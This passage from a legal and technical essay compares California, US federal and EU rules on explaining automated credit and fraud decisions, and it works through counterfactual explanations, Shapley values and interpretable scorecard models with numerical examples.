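The access right resembles the GDPR right that the CJEU recognized in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The explanation must be in plain language and enable the consumer to understand how the technology processed their own information. It "may include" the output and the parameters behind it, so a lender can explain the processing another way. As in the EU, printing a deep network's weights would fail this test, and the rules don't specify how closely a simpler account must match what the network did.

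Payment firms get a concession on how they explain the logic of repeated decisions. A business that has used ADMT on someone more than four times in 12 months may describe the logic in aggregate, by summarizing the year's outputs and the parameters that affected them on average. This is understandable for a firm that scores every transaction, but a customer who asks about one blocked transfer could receive an average dominated by hundreds of transfers that went through. The firm must still explain the outcome, because the concession covers only the logic.

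The draft would also have required a notice after an adverse decision. The CPPA dropped this requirement to reduce the number of notices, pointing out that consumers still get one before the decision. People who are refused must therefore remember or look up a notice they probably clicked past when they applied.

Timing also weakens the opt-out in § 7221. If a consumer opts out before processing starts, the business must not begin. If they opt out later, the business must stop as soon as feasible and within 15 business days, and must tell its service providers to do the same. An online lender may decide within seconds, so opting out helps with a loan application only if the consumer does so before applying. Opting out is fairly easy. The business must offer at least two ways to do it, cannot require an account or a verified identity, and must wait 12 months before asking the person to reconsider.

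### The human appeal exception

A lender need not offer an opt-out at all if consumers can appeal to a human reviewer. The CPPA attaches these conditions:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, and has the authority to change the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to changing the decision, including whatever the consumer submits.
- The business clearly describes how to appeal, and the method is easy and takes few steps.
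- The pre-use notice tells consumers that they can appeal and how.

Most lenders that automate decisions will probably choose this exception, because reviewing only the decisions that people appeal is less work than running a second process for everyone who opts out. Consumers then cannot opt out of the model and can object only after the decision.

The appeal is similar to the human intervention that Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires, but a European company must first show that it had a ground for automating the decision. California, unlike the GDPR, specifies what the reviewer must know. This requirement concerns the model's output, not its inner workings. A reviewer could arguably satisfy it by understanding what a 14% probability of default means and how the lender uses it, without knowing why the network produced that figure for this applicant.

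### Whether fraud prevention is exempt from the opt-out

The final § 7221(b) has three exceptions to the requirement that businesses offer an opt-out from ADMT: human appeal, certain admission and hiring decisions, and certain decisions about allocating work and pay. Only human appeal can apply to a loan or a payment. There is no exception for ADMT used exclusively to prevent fraud, although the law firm Ogletree Deakins stated that there is in a note on the final regulations, which also appeared in the National Law Review.

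The error probably comes from the November 2024 draft, which contained an exception for security, fraud prevention and safety. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* describes that version, and the American Fintech Council, a trade group, welcomed a related provision that spared businesses from explaining their fraud models. The CPPA says in its statement of reasons that it removed the exception.

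The CPPA gave two reasons. The exception had been intended only for profiling at work, in education and in public places, which the revised rules no longer regulated separately. The CPPA also thought businesses could protect themselves sufficiently by offering a human appeal and by denying opt-out requests they believe to be fraudulent. The power to deny requests is fairly narrow, because the business needs a good-faith, reasonable and documented belief that the request itself is fraudulent, and it must explain that belief to the requester. A high fraud score on a payment would not normally be enough, since the account holder may be making a genuine request.

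Businesses may, however, leave out of both the notice and the access response any information that would compromise their ability to resist "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions" or to prosecute those responsible. Similar provisions protect the investigation of security incidents and people's physical safety. A payment firm could probably refuse to disclose the amount that triggers a block or the device features it treats as suspicious.

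This permission covers only the explanation of the logic and the outcome. The firm must still disclose that it uses ADMT, which specific decision it uses it for, and how to opt out or appeal. The word "compromise" also suggests that the firm needs a reason for each thing it withholds. For instance, it would struggle to argue that fraudsters benefit from learning that an automated system made the decision alone.

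A Californian business can also leave out trade secrets. This is much more generous to companies than EU law, under which *Dun & Bradstreet* requires them to show the secrets to an authority or a court first. The CPPA can check afterwards by demanding the business's risk assessment report, which the business must provide within 30 days. The report must set out the logic of the ADMT, with its assumptions and limitations. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before the regulations took effect and still continues.

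### How federal exemptions remove most bank lending

Two federal laws limit how far these rules apply to lenders. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 regulates how financial institutions handle customers' personal information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates credit agencies, the firms that supply their data and the firms that use their reports.

*California Delete Act Exemptions* (Zwicky, 2026) reproduces the CCPA's wording on its exemptions for financial data and credit reporting. The CCPA does not apply to personal information that a business collects, processes, sells or discloses "subject to" the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act or its Californian counterpart, although people can still sue over data breaches. The credit reporting exemption applies only if the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates the activity and the business uses the information only as that act authorises.

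The Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption covers data, not companies. California's attorney general confirmed this in 2020 when responding to comments on the first CCPA regulations (Kagan, 2020). A bank therefore still owes CCPA duties to its employees, and probably to people who browse its website without asking for a financial product. But it bases consumer loan decisions mostly on the application form, the customer's account history and a credit report, and federal law covers all three.

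The CCPA exemption removes most of the data behind automated loan approval, fraud detection and credit scoring from the ADMT rules. *California's new automated decisionmaking technology rules*, by the consultancy Capco, mentions the exemption but predicts that many financial institutions will be subject to the rules because they increasingly automate these decisions, which may be true of the institutions. Bank data is still exempt even though the ADMT rules do not repeat the CCPA's exemptions. The CPPA deleted the cross-references because it considered the CCPA clear enough without them.

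The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers non-bank lenders and many payment firms as well as banks, so a lender does not fall under the CCPA just because it is a fintech. The purpose of the loan matters more, because Gramm-Leach-Bliley protects only people who obtain financial products mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If a sole trader borrows for a business, the CCPA's exemption for financial data does not apply, and the CCPA covers the trader as a California resident.

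EPIC, a US privacy organisation, says in its white paper *Unbridled and Underregulated* (2025) that credit agencies fall under both the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It objects that agencies often sell much more than credit reports and that such exemptions leave harmful data sales unregulated. This criticism also has some force for explanations. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act gives people privacy notices and some control over who receives their data, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them see and correct their files, but neither law gives them an explanation of how a lender's model reached its result.

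### A bank loan, a business loan and a blocked account

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to refuse a Californian's application for a personal loan. The refusal is a significant decision made with automated decision-making technology (ADMT). But if the network processed only the application form, the account history and a credit report, the CCPA does not apply to that data. The applicant therefore gets no pre-use notice, opt-out or access to the network's logic, and must rely on federal law for an explanation.

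A potter who asks a fintech for the same amount to buy a kiln is in a better position. If the fintech is large enough for the CCPA to apply and scores her from sales records and customer reviews, she can ask how its model used them. She can also opt out, or appeal if the fintech offers that instead. Her rights are less clear if the fintech also obtains her personal credit report, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the report and the ADMT rules do not address models that mix exempt and non-exempt data. The fintech might explain the effect of her sales but leave out the report, even if an old debt listed there decided the outcome.

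Personal loans from fintechs can raise a similar problem. A lender might use browsing data that it collected before the person applied for anything. The person could argue that the CCPA covers this data, and the lender could reply that the data became financial data once the lender used it to decide on a loan. If the lender is right, the exemption covers nearly everything a consumer lender feeds into its model.

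In the third case, an online marketplace closes a seller's account after a fraud flag. An account for selling goods is not in itself a financial service, and the CPPA removed "essential goods and services" from the definition of a significant decision. Closing the account therefore probably gives the seller no rights under the ADMT rules. If the marketplace's system also refuses to pay out the seller's balance, the seller can argue that this denies a transfer of funds, which the definition includes.

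The seller's rights may then depend on why they were selling. If a payment company subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act handles the payouts, its data on someone selling household furniture may be exempt from the CCPA, but its data on a professional furniture dealer probably are not. The dealer could demand an explanation and either opt out or appeal, since there is no exception for fraud prevention. The company could still leave out of its explanation the signals that would help other sellers evade its checks.

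Colorado postponed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect, then passed a statute on automated decisions, SB 26-189, in 2026. A lender that operates in both states has to check that statute separately, because California's definitions and data exemptions do not apply in Colorado.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to the bank in the first case and the fintech in the second, whatever data they use and whether a person or a model makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally requires a lender to tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the adverse action notice omits the reasons for refusing a consumer, the consumer has 60 days to request them. Business applicants have similar rights, with looser rules for larger firms.

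According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, even if their connection with creditworthiness is not obvious. A statement that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not enough. The commentary advises against listing more than four reasons, and the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can cite "length of residence", for example, without indicating how long would have been enough.

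The notice does not have to describe the procedure, although the CJEU requires such a description. However, lenders must give the notice to every refused consumer, at least as an offer to supply the reasons, whereas under Article 15 of the GDPR people have to ask for the information.

For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two ways of selecting the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average are the reasons. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

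| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the cut-off | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35 | 80 | 95 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 60 | 62 |
| Existing debt | 48 | 50 | 75 |

Compared with people near the cut-off, the applicant loses 45 points on payment history, 10 on length of credit history and 2 on existing debt. Compared with all applicants, the applicant loses 60, 12 and 27 points on the same factors. A lender that gives two reasons would name payment history and length of credit history under the first comparison, but payment history and existing debt under the second. Both answers are lawful, but they would lead the applicant to work on different things before applying again.

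The commentary also accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. Similarity is easy to check for a scorecard, but with a deep network, a lender would first have to use feature attribution to create something comparable to points. The commentary does not explain how to show similarity when there is nothing in the model to compare the results with.

The federal Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a credit application because they suspect fraud, but not for most blocked payments. A lender that closes one customer's credit card account or cuts the limit must usually give reasons too, unless the customer was inactive or behind on payments. The duty generally does not cover declining a single card purchase at the till, blocking a bank transfer or closing a deposit account, since these are not refusals of credit.

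If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second set of disclosures, which lenders often put in the same letter. The lender must tell the applicant which agency supplied the report, any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered that score. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The SCHUFA judgment takes nearly the opposite approach, since it can make the agency answerable for its score.

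### The consumer bureau's circulars on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in a May 2022 circular that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them. In a footnote, the bureau warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. A lender that uses them must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

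A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample form attached to Regulation B, which lists common reasons that lenders can tick. The bureau told lenders not to tick the closest reason if it did not accurately describe the real one. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they bought or where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details of the behaviour. This would be hard to do with a transformer like Revolut's, which turns thousands of events into a single vector.

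In May 2025, the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed its public position on complex models but did not change the law, because the circulars only interpreted the act and Regulation B, and both still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders can now argue for a more lenient reading with less risk that the bureau will object, but they would still have to explain how a reason can be specific and accurate if they cannot tell whether it influenced the result.

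The bureau has since amended Regulation B twice, but neither amendment was about adverse action notices. The larger one, on discrimination, took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it removes all references to disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The other deals with data on small-business lending (KPMG, 2026).

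The change on disparate impact still matters for opaque models. Disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. People could use the theory to challenge a model based on its results, without knowing how it worked. The National Consumer Law Center says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule guts the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation. If they do, applicants who suspect discrimination will depend more on evidence of how the lender treated them individually, and the stated reasons for refusal are often the only such evidence they have.

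Unlike the CCPA's ADMT rules, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets applicants sue without waiting for the bureau to act. They can seek their actual losses and punitive damages of up to $10,000. However, a plausible but false reason is as hard to detect in an adverse action notice as in an explanation under the GDPR.

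## The view that an explanation produced after the decision is enough

European and US law both require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but not to disclose the model. A company could therefore keep using a deep network that nobody can interpret and produce a post-hoc explanation for each applicant. On this view, the explanation is good enough if the applicant can use it, even if it does not describe what happened inside the network.

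The view goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Wachter and Mittelstadt had earlier denied that the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but with Russell they proposed that companies should give one anyway. Their proposal went beyond the GDPR by covering favourable decisions as well as refusals, and decisions in which an employee took part.

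### The case for leaving the model closed

Wachter and colleagues argue that people need explanations to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a better result next time, and that none of these purposes depends on the model's internal logic. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The applicant then knows what income to aim for and can check whether the lender has the right figure. A description of the network would probably help with neither. Networks in 2017 already had more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory. Wachter and colleagues warn that a duty to explain the internal logic to laypeople could rule out many standard methods.

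The argument borrows from philosophical work on knowledge. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant is risky but would not think so if the applicant's income were higher. The low income then explains the officer's belief, without anyone having to examine the officer's brain. Wachter and colleagues treat a model's output the same way. They add that such an explanation describes only the belief, which may be wrong. Their example is someone who trusts people for being Capricorns. If a lender's model did the same, the lender could give an applicant a true explanation that cited star signs.

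Companies also have reasons to like this approach. A counterfactual discloses one point at which the result changes, so it reveals much less of a trade secret than a formula does. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) adds that companies can compute counterfactuals efficiently and for any type of model. People also find them intuitive, since children learn, between the ages of about five and twelve, to reason about what might have happened. Huang and Grote nevertheless doubt that counterfactuals give people enough to contest a decision.

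They also separate explaining one decision from justifying the use of the model. Experts justify a model by testing its predictions and monitoring it in use. Applicants cannot do this, but they are entitled to know that somebody competent has. If this division of labour works, the notice to an applicant doesn't have to prove that the model is sound. However, Huang and Grote point out that models often do well in training and then fail in practice, for instance because the population has changed. A lender that relies on this division of labour therefore needs good monitoring as well as a clear notice.

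Some lawyers accept a version of this view. In *The Role of Explainable AI (XAI) in EU Law Compliance* (2025), an interview published by the AI consultancy statworx, the law professor Elena Dubovitskaya says that a company can make an opaque prediction understandable afterwards by giving the main factors and their weights, without the full algorithm. The evidence that lenders hold this view is weaker. Górski cites research in which financial institutions ranked explainability high among their priorities and wrote it into internal procedures. But he also notes that they often choose simple models that their staff can work with easily, so their commitment to explainability does not show that they consider post-hoc explanations sufficient.

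### Finding the smallest change that reverses a refusal

Suppose a lender's network takes in many pieces of data, but only two count against a particular applicant: high card use and a recent change of address. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 0.20. With the rest of the applicant's data unchanged, the network gives these estimates:

| | No recent address change | Recent address change |
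|---|---|---|
| Card use not high | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| High card use | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The applicant has both risk factors, so the estimate is 0.35 and the lender refuses the loan.

A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change in the applicant's data that would have led to approval. Wachter and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model and y′ the result that the applicant wanted. The computer then searches for altered data x′ that minimise

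λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large if the altered data miss the desired result, and the second is large if those data are far from the real data. The number λ sets how much the first term counts. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the result is close enough to the target. The procedure resembles training in reverse, because it adjusts the data and keeps the model's weights fixed.

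"Smallest" has no meaning until someone decides how to compare a change in income with a change in age. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each input k, MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, roughly how far a typical person's value is from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much. Because the formula adds up absolute differences, it also tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

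In the example, either of two changes would reverse the refusal on its own, since the estimate falls to 0.07 without high card use and to 0.15 without the address change. Suppose the lender counts card use as high above 80% of the limit, and the applicant uses 90%. Suppose it also counts a move as recent for 12 months, and the applicant moved two months ago. If the median absolute deviations are 20 percentage points and 40 months, the distance is 10/20 = 0.5 for card use and 10/40 = 0.25 for the address change. The formula therefore selects the address change, although the applicant might be able to pay down a card this month and would have to wait ten months for the move to stop counting.

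Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem. They say several different counterfactuals are often more helpful than the closest one, and that the choice should consider how easily a person can change each input. This is sensible, but it gives discretion to the lender, which could report only the card if it would rather not discuss its use of address data.

Their own experiments show how much the distance formula matters. They trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search assigned students fractional values for race. When the researchers allowed only the two values in the data, it changed one student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. Scaling the inputs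 by their median absolute deviations fixed this and made the answers readable. One student, for example, would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0.

For the two black students in the sample, the closest counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the result depends. They consider large-scale statistical analysis a better way to find systematic bias.

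The method also treats inputs as independent. An applicant who pays down a card may have to spend savings that count in their favour, so the advice could fail even though the calculation was right. Wachter and colleagues reply that independence is a reasonable assumption when people use the explanation to look for errors in their data, since a mistake in one field need not affect the others. This defence is weaker when people use the explanation to try to get a different decision by changing their circumstances.

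Counterfactuals have a considerable advantage when nobody can read the network, because anyone with access to the model can check one by entering the altered data and seeing whether the result changes. Explanations from some other post-hoc methods cannot be checked this way. LIME, for example, builds a simpler model that imitates the original near the applicant's case, and its explanation describes the imitation. A counterfactual is true of the original model, although it covers only one alternative and may no longer hold after the lender retrains the model.

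### Dividing the estimated risk among the inputs

Feature attribution answers a different question, namely how much each input contributed to the estimate. A common method uses Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 as a way for partners to divide what they had earned together. Here the inputs are the partners and the estimated risk is what they divide. The share of input i is

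φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain i. The total number of inputs is n, and |S| is the number in the group. The term v(S) is the model's estimate when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. The second bracket is the amount by which input i raises the estimate when it is added to the group. The first bracket is the group's weight, the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. The result is the input's average contribution across all orders.

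With two inputs, there are only two orders. The reference here is an applicant with neither risk factor, whose estimate is 0.05.

| Order | High card use adds | Address change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |
| Address change first | 0.35 − 0.07 = 0.28 | 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The two shares add up to 0.30, the difference between this applicant's estimate and the reference. Shapley values always add up in this way, which is one reason for their appeal, but they take a lot of computation. Twelve inputs form 4,096 groups, and 250 inputs form about 10⁷⁵. For most complex models, the usual software, called SHAP, therefore either samples groups or uses shortcuts that suit the type of model.

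The total is neat, but its division between the two factors is fairly arbitrary. High card use alone adds 0.10, and the address change alone adds 0.02. The remaining 0.18 appears only when both are present, and the formula gives half of it to each. No calculation could determine which of the two caused that part, because the network responds to the combination.

The shares also depend on the reference. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a group in which nobody has moved recently but half have high card use. The average estimate for that group is 0.10. Adding only the applicant's card use raises it to 0.15, while adding only the address change raises it to 0.21. The Shapley values become 0.095 for card use and 0.155 for the address change, so the order of the reasons reverses although neither the applicant nor the network changed. US lenders face the same choice when they pick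 a comparison group for an ordinary scorecard.

### Two notices for the same refusal

Using the first set of Shapley values, the lender could write:

> We refused your application because we estimated your risk of default at 35%, and our limit is 20%. High card use added 19 percentage points to the estimate, and your recent change of address added 11.

A notice based on counterfactuals would read differently:

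> We refused your application because we estimated your risk of default at 35%, and our limit is 20%. If your card use had not been high, the estimate would have been 7%. If you had not changed address recently, it would have been 15%. We would have approved the loan in either case.

Both notices are correct, but the second is clearly better for recourse because the first can mislead the applicant. An applicant who subtracts the 11 points for the address change gets 24%, still above the limit, and would conclude that only paying down the card could help. The model's estimate without the address change is actually 15%, which is below the limit. The figures differ because a Shapley value averages a factor's effect over different orders of adding the factors, while removing the address change from this applicant's file is only one case.

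| Legal requirement | Notice with Shapley values | Notice with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand | Names two inputs and their sizes, but omits that the refusal required both | Makes clear that the refusal required both, but omits the other data the model used |
| Consumer Credit Directive: the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision | Gives each factor's effect on the estimate, but not on the decision | Gives each factor's effect on the decision; like the first notice, it omits the risks of the processing |
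| Regulation B: the specific principal reasons for refusing credit | Gives both reasons, in order of size | Gives both reasons, provided the lender reports both changes |

The US requirement is the easiest to meet, because an adverse action notice only has to name the principal reasons. "High card use" and "recent change of address" would probably meet it, if they are specific enough and the network's decision actually depended on them. But a lender that sent only the closest counterfactual would take a risk, because the notice would mention the change of address and omit the high card use, even though the lender would have approved the loan if card use had been lower.

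In the EU, the counterfactual notice has better support, since the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* that telling people how a variation in their data would have changed the result could be enough. But Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals do not try to explain the logic involved, which Article 15 of the GDPR requires companies to do. This gap mattered little when they were proposing counterfactuals as a voluntary measure. Since the 2025 judgment, a company that relies on counterfactuals alone has to argue that a few true statements about alternative results explain the principles it applied.

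In this example, the lender could fill the gap by adding that it would normally accept either factor alone, but that the two together sharply raise the estimated risk. An applicant could understand that sentence, and it describes the network's behaviour fairly. Such a short explanation is possible because four numbers describe everything relevant. If thirty inputs interact, there may be no short sentence that is both true and complete, and the lender would then have to decide what to leave out.

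The two methods also need different information when a credit agency produces the score and a lender decides on the loan. The agency can calculate Shapley values for its own score without knowing how the lender uses it. Working out what would have secured the loan requires knowledge of the agency's model, the lender's model and the lender's cut-off. Unless the companies cooperate, the agency can say only how different applicant data would have changed its score.

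Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because companies can comply formally while customers learn little that helps them. He thinks the right to an explanation should include a legal justification for the decision. Neither notice contains one. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information on the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The applicant might reasonably ask why a change of address counts as such information, and the answer can't be calculated from the network. Defenders of post-hoc explanations could reply that the applicant at least knows to ask because of the notice.

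### How well explainability research matches the law

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives the properties that explanations need from several fields of European and German law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. It finds that each field requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The main weaknesses are correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches the model, and estimates of confidence in the explanation. Dubovitskaya's support for explaining opaque predictions afterwards therefore depends on better tools. She said in the statworx interview that legal demands could encourage their development.

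She returned to the subject with Fresz and Marco Huber in a 2026 systematic review. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on the right to an explanation, reports that the review found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. The review takes *Dun & Bradstreet* as its reference point, including the CJEU's view that "meaningful" information must be useful, relevant, important and easy to understand. Because the finding concerns the research rather than the methods, it does not prove that a counterfactual notice breaks the law. It does mean that a lender should not assume its notices are lawful just because a technical paper describes a method as suitable for the GDPR.

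*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) more systematically connects legal requirements to explanation methods that work on any kind of model. A legal expert first sorted the AI Act's provisions by who must receive an explanation and what it must cover. The researchers then translated each requirement into demands on three properties: faithfulness to the model, robustness and complexity. They recorded whether the law makes each property mandatory, makes it desirable or leaves it unspecified, and ranked the methods accordingly. The ranking can help a bank choose between methods, but it measures their potential for compliance with the AI Act, so the bank would need a separate analysis for the GDPR.

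Lawyers who have looked at actual explanations are not convinced either. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts gave mixed verdicts on several methods, and the study could not establish that any of them complied with the GDPR. It also describes a 2021 project in which researchers and regulators worked out what an explanation of an automated loan decision should contain. They identified 13 categories, each with a rationale, and wanted the explanation to include how the company had collected the data. Shapley values and counterfactuals cannot show this, because both start with the data already in the model.

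## The view that lenders should use models people can read

A lender does not need a post-hoc explanation if its model is simple enough to read, because it can take the reason for a refusal directly from the calculation that produced it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that companies and public bodies should use such models for any decision that seriously affects people's lives. The paper was published in a journal in 2019, and supporters of interpretable models still rely on it.

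### Rudin's argument

If an explanation matched a model in every case, the lender could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases. The person who receives it cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

This objection is stronger against methods such as LIME than against counterfactuals, which are true of the original model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because which change is smallest differs from person to person and depends on facts outside the database. For example, a lender may consider $1,000 less debt a small change without knowing whether the applicant could manage it.

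Mistakes are also harder to spot in opaque models. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one error. On data from a Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. A judge can also see what the three rules leave out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and allow for it. Similarly, a loan officer who knows that an applicant is about to start a better job could see that a scorecard leaves this out, and allow for it.

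Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily comes at the expense of interpretability. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and missed payments. One of Rudin's reasons is that developers who understand a model can improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

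Rudin proposed two possible policies. The stricter one would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would make companies that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She thought some such policy was necessary because companies can charge for a secret model but would struggle to charge for a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

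### Support from supervisors and banks

European banking supervisors have moved some way towards Rudin's position. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, cite a 2023 recommendation by the European Banking Authority that banks avoid overly complex models if simpler ones give similar results. The authority also warned against using too many inputs. The ECB (2025) expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

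Both documents concern the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need against losses. They do not cover fraud detection or lenders that have no such models. The supervisors' purpose also differs from Rudin's. They want banks to understand their own risks, and a bank could satisfy them without telling a refused customer anything useful.

Many banks prefer simple models, and Schwartz and colleagues describe logistic regression and closely related models as still dominant for estimating default. But Górski reports that banks value interpretability mainly because it helps their developers improve the model, so their preference for simple models is weak evidence that they share Rudin's concern for the people affected.

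### Reading the reasons for a refusal

A scorecard is the simplest example of a readable model. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook, describes it as a logistic regression that first sorts each input into bands and then converts the result into points. Under a common convention, the score falls by 20 points when the odds of default double, so an increase of 1 in the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), lowers the score by about 29 points. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender lists the factors on which the applicant lost the most points.

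Analysts traditionally chose the bands and rounded the points by hand. Newer algorithms search directly for a short list of whole-number points, which is a hard computing problem. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) describes an algorithm that chooses the points by how useful the resulting decisions are.

The applicant in the previous chapter's example had high card use and a recent change of address, and the network estimated their default risk at 35%. A scorecard that gave each factor the same separate effect as the network did would deduct 35 points for card use and 10 for the move. Together, these deductions correspond to a risk of only about 20%, because a scorecard adds up the separate effects and leaves out any further effect of the two factors occurring together.

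An additive model is more flexible. It replaces each weight with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The curve for card use might be flat up to half the limit and then rise steeply. The lender can print every curve. To find the reasons for a decision, it compares each curve's height at the applicant's value with its height at a reference applicant's value.

The version that researchers test most often on credit data is the explainable boosting machine. It is a form of boosted trees in which each tree uses only one input. The algorithm takes the inputs in turn, in small steps, for as many as ten thousand iterations. Adding up all the trees for one input gives its curve. The developer can also allow terms for pairs of inputs, and one such term is enough to reproduce the network's 35%:

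| Term | Increase in log(p / (1 − p)) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| High card use | 1.21 | 35 |
| Recent change of address | 0.36 | 10 |
| Both together | 0.76 | 22 |

Shapley values had to divide the joint effect between the two factors. Here the lender can report the joint effect as a separate reason, though the figures still depend on comparing the applicant with someone who has neither factor.

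Developers can also constrain a neural network, for example by giving each input its own small network and adding up the outputs. Each small network's output can then be plotted as a curve, and the lender finds the reasons for a decision as in any other additive model.

Another way is to force the estimated risk to move in only one direction when a given input rises. For income, the developer can allow only zero or negative weights on it in the first layer and only zero or positive weights in all later layers, and choose a nonlinear function that never decreases. A higher income then lowers the values in every layer or leaves them unchanged, so an applicant who earns more can never get a higher estimated risk if nothing else changes.

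This prevents some absurd refusals and means that following advice to earn more cannot hurt an applicant's chances. But it does not show how much income mattered in a particular case, because income's effect still depends on all the other inputs. The lender would need a post-hoc method to find out. Rudin places such lightly constrained models at the opposite end of the spectrum from fully transparent ones.

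### Accuracy on tables of features

Researchers usually compare models by AUC, which is how often a model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter, or a fraudulent payment as riskier than a legitimate one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Schwartz and colleagues used loans from Lending Club, a US platform that matched borrowers with investors. They trained the models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans made from then until the end of 2018. The data had 87 inputs, and about a fifth of the borrowers defaulted. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) gives figures for a widely used set of European card payments.

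| Data | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 66.5% | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| European card payments | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

The additive model matched or beat the boosted trees both times, but Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, so better-tuned trees might have beaten the additive model. The card data are a poor test of interpretability because the inputs are anonymised, so a bank that printed the curves could not tell a customer what any of them measured.

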